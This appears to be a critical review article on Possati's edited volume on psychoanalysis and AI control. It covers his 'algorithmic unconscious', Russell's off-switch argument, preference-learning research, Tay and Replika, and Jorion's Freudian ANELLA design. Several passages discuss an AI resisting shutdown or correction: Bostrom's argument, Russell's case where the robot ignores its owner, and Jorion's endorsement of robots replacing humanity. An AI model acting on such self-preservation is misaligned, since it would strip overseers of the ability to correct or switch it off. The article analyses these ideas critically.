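# "Humanizing Artificial Intelligence" (2023), edited by Luca M. Possati: psychoanalysis and the problem of controlling AI

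## Possati's idea of an unconscious in AI, 2020 to 2022

*Humanizing Artificial Intelligence: Psychoanalysis and the Problem of Control* is a collection of essays edited by the philosopher Luca M. Possati and published by De Gruyter in 2023. It is about the control problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems, including very capable ones, do what people want, and that people can correct them when they do not. Five other authors wrote the chapters, and they do not share one thesis. Possati (2023) contributed only a four-page introduction, which is hard to follow without knowing the idea he had developed since 2020, the "algorithmic unconscious". He uses this term for the unconscious human projections and identifications that shape AI systems and people's dealings with them.

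Possati had worked on phenomenology and the history of philosophy before he first published on the subject, as a researcher in philosophy at the University of Porto. By 2025, when he endorsed a book by Levy (2025) on AI and psychoanalysis, he was an assistant professor at the University of Twente in the Netherlands.

### The psychoanalytic terms

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, used the term "unconscious" for the wishes, memories and conflicts that shape people's behaviour without their awareness. Its core is repressed material, which the mind actively keeps out of awareness and which returns in disguise in dreams, slips of the tongue and symptoms. Freud therefore distinguished what people merely fail to notice from what they resist noticing, a distinction that is important to Possati's argument.

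Freud also divided the mind into three agencies. The Id holds the drives, the Ego plans consciously and deals with the outside world, and the Super-Ego contains the rules a person has internalised from parents and society.

Projection means attributing one's own feelings or wishes to someone or something else. In projective identification, which Melanie Klein described in 1946, a person projects part of the self into another, treats the other as having it, and may lead the other to act accordingly. Possati mainly follows the analysts Wilfred Bion and Thomas Ogden. Ogden distinguished three phases. The person first fantasizes about placing a part of themselves in someone else, then puts real pressure on the other to feel and behave to match, and finally gets the feeling back in a more bearable form once the other has coped with it.

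One of Ogden's patients, Mr K., could not admit to feeling greedy. He paid his bills late and called the analysis a waste of time, until the analyst began to feel greedy for charging him and had trouble ending sessions on time. Once the analyst understood where the feeling came from and could live with it, Mr K. had a chance to do the same.

The other terms come from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. His "imaginary" is the domain of images through which people form a picture of themselves, and his "symbolic" is the domain of language, law and social rules.

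### The 2020 paper

Possati (2020), in *Algorithmic unconscious*, began with "machine behaviour", a research programme that Iyad Rahwan and colleagues had set out a year earlier. They wanted to study AI systems roughly as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their surroundings as well as examining their internal workings. Possati took an example from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, in which a system identifies the poorest part of the population and sends them advertisements for student loans. Many borrow, but then a recession comes, and they cannot find work or repay the loans and end up poorer. An engineer who looked only at the program would not find that outcome in it, because it also depends on the borrowers and the labour market.

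Possati turned to the French sociologist Bruno Latour to describe such mixtures of people and machines. Latour's actor-network theory treats humans and artefacts alike as actors in a network, where they exchange abilities and change one another. When a network works well, people stop noticing it and attend only to its inputs and outputs. Latour called this a black box. Possati thought the method useful but complained that Latour had no real theory of AI, so he set out to extend the method using Lacan's ideas.

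Lacan's "mirror stage" concerns a child of six to eighteen months who cannot yet walk or speak. The child sees another child in the mirror and tries to reach it, but touches only glass. Then it notices that the mirror doubles everything in the room, including the adult holding the child. It can find the original of every face but one, and concludes that this face is its own. The child enjoys the discovery because it sees its body as a whole for the first time. But its identity now depends on a reversed image outside itself.

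Possati retold this scene as a Latourian network of child, mirror and surrounding people and objects, in which no single member produces the recognition. Afterwards the child keeps the image and forgets the mirror, the adult and the furniture that made it possible. That forgetting is a black box, and Possati argues that the unconscious is one too. The mirror, a technical object, therefore helps form the unconscious.

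Possati then argued in the opposite direction, from the unconscious to technology. In Lacan's version of the Oedipus complex, the child wants to return to its early union with the mother. A prohibition, which Lacan called the "Name of the Father", blocks the wish and diverts the child into language. Possati counted language as an artefact, so here an unconscious wish gives rise to a technology. He concluded that AI continues the same movement as the third medium, after images and language, in which human beings look for themselves.

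He illustrated this with a neural network for speech recognition, in four phases:

- People build a machine that they intend to be as intelligent as they are.
- They watch what it does and judge whether it resembles their own behaviour and whether it can work with them.
- If the judgement is favourable, they credit the machine with a mind.
- The machine, having learned human speech, now interprets people, and people may start to think of themselves as machines, as cognitive scientists do when they describe the mind as a computer.

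Possati's argument is doubtful where it equates black boxes with repression. He argued that neither a programmer nor a user needs to know how the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) works, so the tensions between human desire, logic and hardware stay out of sight. But by the definition he took from Freud, repression involves resistance. A programmer who becomes curious about the compiler can read its documentation without first overcoming any resistance in her own mind. Possati did suggest a motive for science, where he thought researchers close a debate because they fear disorder, but he gave no comparable motive for the compiler.

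He also expected critics to call the account a metaphor and ask for a mechanism. Such a critic might argue that if humans identify with machines, then machines should identify with humans, which is absurd. Possati answered that identification runs only from humans to machines. This removes the absurdity but does not supply a mechanism.

### The 2021 book

In *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2021), Possati looked for the mechanism in projective identification. He argued that people split off some of their abilities and anxieties, press a machine to simulate them, and can take them back once the simulation has confirmed that these abilities and anxieties exist outside themselves. He called this process "emotional programming" and held that it comes before any programming in code.

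Ogden's recipient was a person who could feel the pressure and cope with it. To put an artefact in that position, Possati drew on the British analyst Donald Winnicott's idea of "transitional objects", the blankets and teddy bears that help small children bear separation from their mothers. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that people merely project onto religious symbols because a symbol, unlike AI, cannot respond. A blanket cannot respond either, so if it is enough for projective identification, AI loses the special status he wanted for it. If a response is necessary, Winnicott's objects are poor support for his argument.

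Freud found evidence of the unconscious in slips and malfunctions, and Possati looked for the equivalents in computing. He began with errors, using a scheme by the logician Giuseppe Primiero that divides a computing system into levels, from the designer's intention through the algorithm, the programming language and the machine code down to electrical charge. An error is a mismatch between these levels. Possati wanted to know why the team had made the error, and suspected a failed projective identification within the group. As an experiment, he proposed collecting all the bugs in a system, carrying out a psychological analysis of the group that built it, and checking whether kinds of bug go with kinds of group dynamics. This is the most useful suggestion in the book because the result could count against his idea, but he left it to future research.

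He interpreted harmful bias in the same way. His cases include face recognition systems that learned mainly from pictures of white European men, and GPT-2, an early language model whose texts about Muslims repeatedly turned to violence and terrorism. But he also listed ordinary causes of bias, such as incomplete training data, spurious correlations and the narrow social make-up of engineering teams, and these already explain much of the bias in his cases. GPT-2 learned from web pages written by many strangers, so its programmers' unconscious can explain little of its bias. A smaller and more plausible claim would be that a psychoanalyst might help to find out why a team overlooked the gaps in its photographs.

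The strangest symptom Possati described is a need for something like sleep. In 2020 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that a brain-like "spiking" network became unstable after long periods of unsupervised learning. They steadied it with random noise resembling the input neurons receive in deep sleep. Possati took the network's need for noise as another expression of the algorithmic unconscious. But the researchers said that most people who work on AI never encounter this problem, because ordinary artificial networks use global mathematical operations that keep their activity within bounds. The finding is therefore weak evidence about AI in general.

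The book's last proposal is for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with a range of abilities like a human being's. Possati took his model from neuropsychoanalysis, a field in which Mark Solms and others try to connect Freud's theory with brain research. After discussing Anella, Paul Jorion's Freudian language program, he sketched a system in three layers:

- The lowest simulates seven basic emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had identified in mammals: seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.
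- An Ego layer handles language, attention and planning, under the influence of the emotional layer.
- A Super-Ego layer learns social conventions and acts as a censor.

Information that fails to pass from one layer to another becomes noise, which is the machine's version of the repressed. Possati presented all this as design principles rather than engineering. He also reported that Panksepp had no confidence that existing AI methods could compute such emotional processes.

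### In the machine, in people or between them?

Possati's stated position is that the unconscious lies in the relation between humans and AI. In both texts he denied attributing consciousness or feelings to machines and said he was studying how the human unconscious and AI interact, but he did not keep to this position.

| Passage | What the algorithmic unconscious is | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
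| Possati, 2020, on his aims | The interaction of the human unconscious with AI | In the relation |
| Possati, 2020, on logic and hardware | Hidden negotiations between human desire and technical limits | In the relation, as the system's design embodies it |
| Possati, 2020, on bugs | The instability of AI | In the machine |
| Possati, 2021, on projective identification | A human unconscious that lives on in the machine | In people first, then in the machine |
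| Possati, 2021, on noise | An "id of the machine" that includes projections, materials and old specifications | In the machine |
| Possati, 2021, on large software systems | Billions of lines of code that exceed any individual mind | In the software that surrounds people |
| Possati, 2021, on general AI | A Freudian unconscious that a future system could develop | In the machine itself |

Possati sometimes announced that he was adding a new sense to a concept, but two of his statements are harder to reconcile. He wrote that an emotion cannot pass into code and can only influence how people think out and write it. Later in the same chapter, he described projective identification as a flow of data that no string of numbers can capture, but that the machine absorbs, transforms and may transmit to other machines. He insisted that he meant this literally, but a digital computer can only process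 what someone or something has encoded for it. By then he had also relaxed the one-way rule of 2020 and allowed for projective identification from machines to humans and from machine to machine.

The first statement is the defensible one. People with unconscious motives make design choices that have effects. On this reading, the unconscious belongs to makers and users, and the machine contains only traces of it. Possati's practical proposal, a kind of "therapy" for AI, requires only this claim. An analyst would work with teams of programmers and designers, separate the conflicts that affect the design from those that do not, and later observe mixed groups of people and AI systems.

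### Replika

Possati's most concrete case is Replika, a companion chatbot. Pediconi and Brunori, who studied its users in 2025, describe it as software that recognises and responds to emotions, so that users can "build a relationship" with a virtual character. Before Replika, its creator, Eugenia Kuyda, made a chatbot from the text messages of a close friend, Roman Mazurenko, who had died.

Possati (2022), in *Psychoanalyzing artificial intelligence*, used this history to argue that unconscious human processes influence both the design of AI and its behaviour. He wrote that Replika came out of a trauma and a work of mourning, Freud's term for the slow and painful detachment from someone who has died, and claimed to find traces of both in the product. He discussed this origin alongside accusations that Replika had incited users to murder and suicide, although its makers intended it to provide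 friendship and psychological help.

The 2021 book's scheme fits the case fairly well. A bereaved person wishes for a friend who still answers, puts that wish into a program, shapes the program until it answers, and gets some comfort from it. Users with losses of their own can repeat the process. The link between the maker's life and the product is also much firmer here than it is with software bugs.

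It is less clear that the link is unconscious. Kuyda has spoken publicly about her friend's death and how it led to her work, so she knew her grief was a motive. To show repression, one would need features of Replika that she did not intend and that her mourning explains best. The incitements are the obvious candidates, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its users could encourage a dangerous plan whatever its maker had lived through.

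Users' behaviour has a rival explanation. Monti and colleagues (2026), who also discuss Replika, cite decades of research in which people ascribed human behaviour to technology and applied social rules to it, without needing to believe consciously that it was human. This supports Possati to the extent that people respond to machines in ways they do not fully notice. But it does not show that they are repressing anything, and Possati had said that repression was the part of Freud's theory he meant.

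### Reviews and later uses

Marc Cheong (2024), of the University of Melbourne, reviewed Possati's 2021 book in *AI & Society*, the journal that also published the Replika study. Cheong cites *Freud: The Making of an Illusion* by Frederick Crews, one of Freud's harshest critics. The dispute over Freud matters because much of Possati's argument depends on Freud being broadly right. In his book, Possati had acknowledged the criticisms and replied that the basic claims of psychoanalysis remain valid. He cited research on mental processes that never reach awareness, but this research, again, does not show repression. Elsewhere he wrote that for a reader who rejects the psychoanalytic assumption, "the discussion ends immediately".

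Other writers have taken up the idea more warmly. *On the algorithmic unconscious*, a commentary that also deals with the 2023 volume, presents Possati as a pioneer in applying psychoanalysis to AI. That is generous, since Sherry Turkle had written about computers as projections of the self in 1984 and about AI and psychoanalysis in 1988, as Possati noted. Turkle mainly studied what projection does to people, and Possati saw his contribution as asking what it does to AI. Black and Johanssen (2025) place him in a wider group of authors who ask what AI reveals about being human. Most of that scholarship follows Lacan, while Possati's 2021 book draws at least as much on Klein, Bion and Ogden.

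The French telecommunications firm Orange has also drawn on projective identification, using it to introduce a survey of 1,019 people who imagined or recalled a relationship with a chatbot as a close friend, romantic partner, life coach or customer adviser. A questionnaire can record what people say about such relationships, but it is a poor way to detect a process they are, by definition, unaware of.

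Possati meanwhile kept revising the framework. In *Unconscious networks* (2023), he called his approach "technoanalysis" and combined ideas from Freud and Latour with biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things.

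## The 2023 argument from the control problem to the unconscious, and its critics

Possati published two books in 2023 and claimed much more in one than in the other. In the introduction to *Humanizing Artificial Intelligence*, Possati wrote that the volume does not define a method, draw universal conclusions about technology or the mind, or defend psychoanalysis or any of its schools. In *Unconscious Networks*, Possati called Freud's method the only real science of the mind.

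The volume's 110 pages fit the modest description. Paul Jorion designs a machine on Freudian lines, and Hub Zwart asks what Lacan's theory and AI can teach each other. Kerrin Jacobs writes about loneliness and AI companions, and André Nusselder about video referees in football. Roberto Redaelli discusses the moral status of AI systems and works with a philosophy of technology called postphenomenology rather than with psychoanalysis. The argument that leads from control to the unconscious takes up about two pages of Possati's introduction:

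1. Technologies are hard to control. David Collingridge described the dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.
2. In the case of AI, people understand the control problem in two ways. Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark ask how to prevent a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, from harming humanity. Possati called this reading alarmist. He preferred that of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which he took to be about the relationship between people and machines.
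3. Russell holds that a machine's objectives have to match what people want, but that nobody knows how to define human objectives completely and correctly. People often act against their own preferences. Machines also change those preferences, because they change what people experience.
4. Unconscious dynamics influence AI. Understanding them is therefore "essential to ensuring that we have better control of AI systems".

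The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Russell says people cannot state their objectives partly because they have limited powers of calculation, are inconsistent, differ from one another and change over time. None of these reasons requires repression. Someone may be unable to say what she would want in a situation she has never considered because she has not yet formed a preference, not because she is hiding one from herself.

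Possati's use of the Collingridge dilemma has a similar weakness. He wrote that it concerns people's perception of technology and their awareness of its effects, which makes it sound like a matter for psychoanalysis. But Collingridge meant ignorance of a technology's future effects, such as smog from cars, which psychoanalysis could not have predicted.

Collingridge's remedy was to keep a technology easy to change even after it has spread. This is close to the part of the control problem about correcting AI systems. In *Unconscious Networks*, Possati judged the remedy inadequate for technologies like AI but did not explain where it fails.

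### Technoanalysis

*Unconscious Networks* contains a better version of the last step, in which Possati followed the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge in treating control as a problem of communication. A robot ordered to make sure nobody burgles a house might burn the house down. To avoid this, people have to know what they want and express it in a form a machine can carry out. Possati thought psychoanalysis could help by clarifying people's desires and what they project onto machines. This gives the unconscious a definite role, because if a person hides a wish from herself, her instructions will be wrong in a way she cannot correct just by wording them more carefully.

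His method, technoanalysis, treats a device as a series of "mediations", or ways it links a person to the world. The analyst looks for "anti-mediations", the points where something resists this link, and then proposes changes to the design.

Possati's example is Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a display that Google withdrew in 2015. He found that YouTube comments on promotional videos mixed enthusiasm with fear of damage to the eyes and brain. He concluded that Google had tried to merge the device with its wearer, and that this made people uneasy about the border between human and machine. He suggested that Google might instead have connected the glasses to other devices, told the story of their design, or used different materials.

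But he also reported that the glasses were expensive, overheated, ran for only four hours, raised worries about privacy and had no clear purpose. Those faults could explain the failure without any unconscious unease, and Possati did not test one explanation against the other. The case is also about whether people will accept a product, so it gives little help to an engineer who needs to know what goals an AI system should have.

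### Russell's remedy and Bostrom's argument

The volume's subtitle echoes that of Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Possati quoted Russell's account of the problem but left out his solution. Russell proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do.

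The uncertainty gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the robot lets the owner decide, and she always stops a bad plan and allows a good one, the average rises to 6. A robot built to serve her preferences will therefore not disable its off switch.

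This result depends on her judgement, however. If she decides wrongly 40% of the time, letting her decide is worth only 2, the same as going ahead. If she errs more often, the robot serves her better by ignoring her, according to its own estimate. Human irrationality can therefore directly weaken human control. This is a stronger reason to study irrationality than any Possati gave. He did not discuss the technical research on preference learning, which Russell had helped to start in 2000.

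Calling Bostrom's argument "alarmist" does not refute it either. Bostrom argued in 2014 that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. A very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could then cause a catastrophe without any malice. To refute this, a critic would have to show that one of the premises is false. Possati objected that such talk encourages apocalyptic visions and excessive concern, which might be true even if Bostrom were right.

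In *Unconscious Networks*, Possati added Wooldridge's point that more computing power does not by itself produce more intelligence. That affects when a superintelligence might arrive, but not what it would do. He also wrote that general AI belonged, for the moment, to "the world of fantasy", but progress since 2023 has made this a poor reason to set Bostrom aside.

Possati also exaggerated the difference between the two readings. Russell too takes the danger from superintelligence seriously, and both he and Bostrom worry that a machine will pursue an objective its makers specified badly.

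### An app and two explanations

Suppose that someone opens an app 88% of the times she picks up her phone, but says she wants to stop. Let R be the app's value to her, compared with leaving it closed, and let b be the strength of a compulsion to open it. A simple model gives the probability that she opens it:

P(open) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R + b))

Without b, this is a standard model in preference learning. It describes a person who usually picks the better option but sometimes makes random mistakes. With b, two very different people produce the same behaviour:

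| Explanation | R | b | Openings now | Openings if the compulsion vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the app | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| She would rather not use it, but feels compelled | −1 | 3 | 88% | 27% |

More observations would give a more exact value for R + b, but would not show how much of it is R and how much is b. A recommendation system that treats every opening as a sign of value would in effect adopt the first explanation and offer her more of the same. *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that such a system cannot detect from behaviour alone that a viewer hated a video he watched to the end. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

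Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the difficulty is. They divided a person into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. Even an observer who can already predict everything the person will do therefore can't infer the reward function from behaviour alone.

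The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the app user has no preferences and follows a fixed routine. In another, she values exactly what she does at every moment, so she never makes a mistake. Any sensible explanation also has a reversed version that is about equally simple, in which she hates everything she seems to like and always acts against her preferences.

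They offered only informal arguments for their conjecture that an explanation most people would accept is more complex than these. They concluded that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

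The problem remains even if the user says she wants to stop, because speaking is also behaviour, and an observer has to assume something about when people speak truly. Choices made in advance, such as a limit she sets the night before, may be better evidence about R if the compulsion acts only when the phone is in her hand. In an experiment on digital addiction that *Recommended Selves* cites, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own use and kept them to the final weeks, even without a reward.

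But this assumes that the person who plans has more authority than the person who acts. A Freudian could doubt that, because the wish to stop might come from the Super-Ego, as guilt about a pleasure the person really does want.

### Preference research in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work tries to separate preferences from bias by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. If one option succeeds 60% of the time but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes, it will seem to her to succeed 80% of the time. She will then behave exactly like an unbiased user who has the same starting beliefs and whose option really does succeed 80% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which user is biased.

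Confirmation bias is different, because a user who has it discounts bad news more heavily the more confident she already is. To detect it, the observer can make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues calculated how many failures are enough to tell the two apart at a chosen error rate. Whether an observer could detect this bias without intervening is still an open question.

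Their model covers distorted perception rather than compulsion. The app user may know how the app makes her feel. A comparable experiment for her would change b without changing R, for instance by turning off notifications. But an experimenter who does this has already assumed that the notifications belong to the compulsion rather than to what she values in the app.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user with a deliberate system that decides whether to start and an impulsive one that decides how long to stay. If she spends 40 minutes on tempting content and 10 on content she values more, an algorithm that aims for longer use will keep offering the tempting content until she refuses it more than three times out of four. The model divides the mind without assuming repression, and this division is enough to explain why people might struggle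 to show a machine what they want.

Another approach modifies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's choices between its answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes weighting each choice by an estimate of how rational the person was when making it, and that estimate is itself a normative assumption.

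All of these methods look for preferences that already exist. But according to research cited in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people often form a preference only when asked. In some experiments, people chose A over B but then rated B higher. In such cases, there may be no settled value of R for a machine or an analyst to discover.

Preferences also change, and this part of Russell's argument has become its own research topic. One proposal is to give people what they would want if they knew more, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this does not settle how to help someone whose informed preferences change. Designers who assume that preferences stay fixed can also end up rewarding a system for changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for change. Each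 tends either to permit influence that people would not want or to make the system too cautious.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values. They think developers should regulate how AI affects all four over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. Like Possati, they believe machines shape what people want, but they base this on behavioural economics, psychology and social theory. These fields therefore offer rival explanations to psychoanalysis, which has to predict something that they do not.

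### Can psychoanalysis be tested?

To determine b, a theory of the unconscious needs evidence that is independent of how often the user opens the app. An analyst might infer from her dreams and free associations that the app distracts her from a painful memory. The analyst would then have to predict, for example, when she will use it most or how her use will change once she has dealt with the memory. Using the numbers above, the rate at which she opens the app should fall from 88% to 27% if the compulsion disappears, but stay the same if she simply likes the app.

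The prediction should also differ from what a theory of habit implies. If she uses the app only out of habit, blocking it for long enough should weaken the urge, but if using it protects her from a memory, she might replace it with something else that does the same.

Even a fall to 27% would leave some doubt, since she might have changed only because the analyst led her to expect it. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued in 1984 that, for this reason, suggestion contaminates the evidence from psychoanalytic treatment. Karl Popper had objected more broadly that psychoanalysis is not a science because no observation could refute it. Grünbaum disagreed and thought that Freud's claims could be refuted.

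In *Unconscious Networks*, Possati answered both, following Baldini's work on Freud's method. The analyst offers the patient a "construction", a hypothesis about where the symptom came from. If the patient improves, the analyst suggests the opposite of the improvement. Improvement that came from suggestion should disappear, because positive and negative suggestion are equally strong and cancel out. Possati argued that any improvement that remains must come from a true construction.

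This is a serious attempt to solve the problem, but it has gaps. Possati said the two kinds of suggestion are equally strong but gave no measurements. The patient might also have improved because time passed or her life changed, and that improvement could survive the test even if the construction were false.

Constructions are also harder to refute with this method than Possati claimed. If the patient gets worse, the analyst counts the construction as true, because the truth can be hard to bear. If an improvement disappears under the opposite suggestion, the construction may still be true but incomplete. Only the absence of any reaction clearly counts against it. Elsewhere in the book, Possati wrote that even a true construction may fail to remove the patient's resistance, so an analyst could explain almost any result obtained with the app.

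Intervention is still the right idea, since Biechy and colleagues showed that it can sometimes reveal what observation cannot. Unlike the analysts, however, they worked out beforehand what each kind of user would do and how often the test would be wrong. Analysts could similarly write down their predictions for a group of app users, give half of them the analyst's real interpretation and the other half an invented one delivered with equal conviction, and compare how often each group opened the app afterwards. Possati regards double-blind trials as impossible in psychotherapy because patients cannot all receive the same active ingredient. This comparison would not require that, although it would be hard to keep the analysts from knowing which interpretation was real.

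Without such results, it is too strong to call psychoanalysis "essential" to controlling AI. The volume cannot justify the word either, because it deliberately leaves out any defense of psychoanalysis.

### Reception

The volume has attracted little published comment and appears to have no journal reviews. Cheong's review concerns the 2021 book. *On the algorithmic unconscious*, added to the PhilArchive repository in February 2025, discusses the volume most directly and asks whether psychoanalytic principles can humanise AI. Its abstract misnames the editor as "Fabio Tollon Possati" and credits him with the view that AI would benefit from neuropsychoanalysis and the neuroscience of emotion. That view comes from the 2021 book and does not appear in the 2023 introduction.

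In the abstract, Razinsky remarks that algorithms may know more about people than people know about themselves, but that this knowledge "remains foreign to their subjectivity". In the app example, a system could predict every time the user opens the app, but not whether the user is glad to have opened it.

Possati does not seem to have published anything on alignment since 2023, but other psychoanalytic writers have taken up the subject, including in two essays published by the American Psychoanalytic Association. *The Digital Looking-Glass* keeps the term "algorithmic unconscious" for the hatred, envy and fear that people leave in training data, but denies that AI systems take in these projections in any psychological sense. *Latency, Containment, and Paced Intelligence* proposes a framework for alignment based on timing, because people need time to work through what they feel and AI systems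 do not.

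## Can human desire be built into a machine? Jorion and Zwart

The first two chapters of Possati's volume give opposite answers to this question. Paul Jorion, an anthropologist who worked on AI at British Telecom in the late 1980s, thinks engineers can give a machine a working copy of human drives and emotions, and that the machine could then acquire a moral sense as a child does. The philosopher Hub Zwart follows Lacan and argues that desire is not an algorithm.

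Jorion expects people to give machines full autonomy as soon as the machines make better decisions than people do. He does not think rules alone will keep the machines safe. He points out that laws cannot hold a human society together unless most people behave decently without consulting them. A robot would also have to behave well of its own accord, and rules would only add "a final touch of control".

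### Tay and Asimov's laws

Jorion uses Tay as a warning. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it after 16 hours because it was making racist and sexist jokes and denying the Holocaust. He thinks Tay did this because it had no personality. Its only history was its conversations, so it adopted the opinions of whoever talked to it. Filtering its output would have helped, but Jorion thinks it is more important that offensive words not come up in the first place. Tay had a large vocabulary, but none of its words carried any emotional weight.

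Tay's behavior can be explained partly by a weakness that Microsoft admitted to overlooking, which let a group of users make Tay repeat vile statements, as Engadget reported in *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016). Repeating these statements did not mean that Tay had adopted the opinions in them. Jorion suggests that Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot, had done well in China because people there are more deferential and punishment comes faster. If so, the users mattered at least as much as Tay's lack of a childhood.

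Jorion contrasts Tay with the robots of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who gave them three laws in the 1940s:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first two laws.

According to Jorion, Tay would have behaved if it had followed these laws. But the second law would have required Tay to obey a user who told it to repeat an insult. The first law could have prevented this only if Tay understood that insults do harm. Asimov's laws therefore work only for a robot with some moral sense, and this supports Jorion's position better than his own argument about Tay does.

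His other objections are sound. A robot that may not injure anyone might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. Armies want robots that can hurt people, and owners of expensive robots will want the robots to defend themselves.

Jorion also discusses an alternative that Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed in 2009. Their laws apply to the people who design and use robots, and one requires a robot to hand control smoothly back to a person. Jorion accepts this for machines under human supervision but drops it when he turns to autonomous ones. This proposal bears more directly on the control problem than any other in his chapter.

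### A machine on Freudian lines

In Jorion's model, people have urges that build up until something relieves them, and then build up again. Hunger rises during the morning, disappears at lunch and returns by evening. He treats thirst, tiredness and sexual desire in the same way, and derives nearly all other behaviour from the urge to reproduce. People in cities also need money to buy food, so they work as an indirect way of relieving hunger.

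Memory connects these urges to the world, because it records which actions brought relief and which did not. Each memory also keeps the mood of the original experience. Freud's three agencies then become three pieces of software:

- The Id is a network of memories with weighted links between them. It runs whatever a person does without paying attention. When a driver is busy with a quarrel between the children in the back seat, the Id keeps the car out of the ditch.
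- The Ego makes deliberate plans and divides them into steps. Jorion thinks that existing algorithms can already do most of this.
- The Super-Ego is a ranked set of rules that filters what the Id produces, for instance by stopping someone from mentioning another person's big nose.

Unlike Freud's Id, this one mostly handles routine and contains little conflict. Jorion did include repression in *Thought as Word Dynamics*, a manuscript from 2000. He described speech as a path through a network of words, and neurosis as an emotional imbalance that blocks some paths, so the speaker can reach certain words only by long detours. This is more precise than Possati's idea that repressed information becomes noise, because a programmer could look for the blocked path.

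The Super-Ego in this design is still a set of rules that checks a machine's output, much like the filter Jorion thought insufficient for Tay. Any improvement has to come from the Id, where decent words are meant to come up first.

### ANELLA

Jorion had built a program with such a network at British Telecom between 1987 and 1990. He called it ANELLA, for "Associative Network with Emergent Logical and Learning Abilities". In most networks of this kind, words are points and the relations between them are lines. In *An alternative neural network representation for conceptual knowledge*, Jorion (1989) reversed this and put the words on the lines.

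ANELLA started with the word "mummy" and attached other words to it, such as "daddy" and "milk". When a user entered a new word, the program prompted the user to relate it to one already stored. The new word took on the emotional value of the word it was attached to. A word's value fell whenever ANELLA used it, so the program did not repeat itself and eventually had nothing left to output. After the conversation, ANELLA raised or lowered the values of the words it had used, depending on how much the user had appreciated them.

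The following numbers are invented. Suppose ANELLA says the words with the highest values first, halves a word's value when using it, and stops when no value is above 5. It has just learned "grandma" and attached it to "mummy". The user enjoys hearing about the family, which adds 1 to the old starting values of the family words, but is bored by the milk, which subtracts 1.

| Word | Starting value | After ANELLA has used it | Starting value next time |
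|---|---|---|---|
| mummy | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| grandma | 10, inherited from "mummy" | 5 | 11 |
| milk | 8 | 4 | 7 |

Suppose some users teach ANELLA an insult and attach it to "neighbour", which has a value of 6. The insult also starts at 6, so ANELLA will use it. If the users applaud every time, its value reaches 12 after six conversations, and it comes up before "mummy". ANELLA would then have learned abusive language from its users, as Tay did.

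Jorion believes that a proper upbringing would shield the program from this. But his chapter doesn't include the further rule this requires, for example that early values change slowly or that a stranger's applause counts for less than a parent's. Jorion came closer to such a rule in *The elementary units of meaning* (2000), where he argued that people find words they learned early more quickly because their networks hold more instances of them. But a determined group of users could also supply many instances.

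Using emotional values as a conscience raises another difficulty. The network in *Thought as Word Dynamics* contains only words with content, such as "rose" or "red". Words with a grammatical function, including "not", come in later to turn a path into a sentence. "The Holocaust happened" and "the Holocaust did not happen" therefore follow the same path, with the same emotional values. Something other than those values has to make a machine prefer the true sentence.

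The chapter reports no experiment with the full model. Jorion proposes simulating a male and a female robot whose urges rise and fall during the day, and watching how they behave towards each other. This would test the drives but not the moral sense. Wang (2025), in *Functional Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning*, also treats emotion as a kind of value on a network of concepts, but this work is theoretical too and starts from assumptions that Wang calls unproven.

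Jorion concedes that if ANELLA's "parents" and "teachers" had been racists and misogynists, the program would have become racist and misogynistic too. So a childhood guarantees only that a machine resembles the people who raised it. Someone still has to choose those people, and correct the machine if the choice was bad.

The end of the chapter shows why this does not worry Jorion more. He thinks it would be easier to build robots that replace humanity than to save humanity or settle it on other planets. He quotes Asimov's opinion that robots, once intelligent enough, should replace people, and adds that he has advocated a similar view since 2016. The robots' upbringing is then meant to produce better successors, a strange aim in a book about control. Robots with urges to survive and reproduce would also have their own reasons to resist being switched off, whereas Russell's machine is supposed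 to want only what its owner wants.

### Written constitutions and Grok

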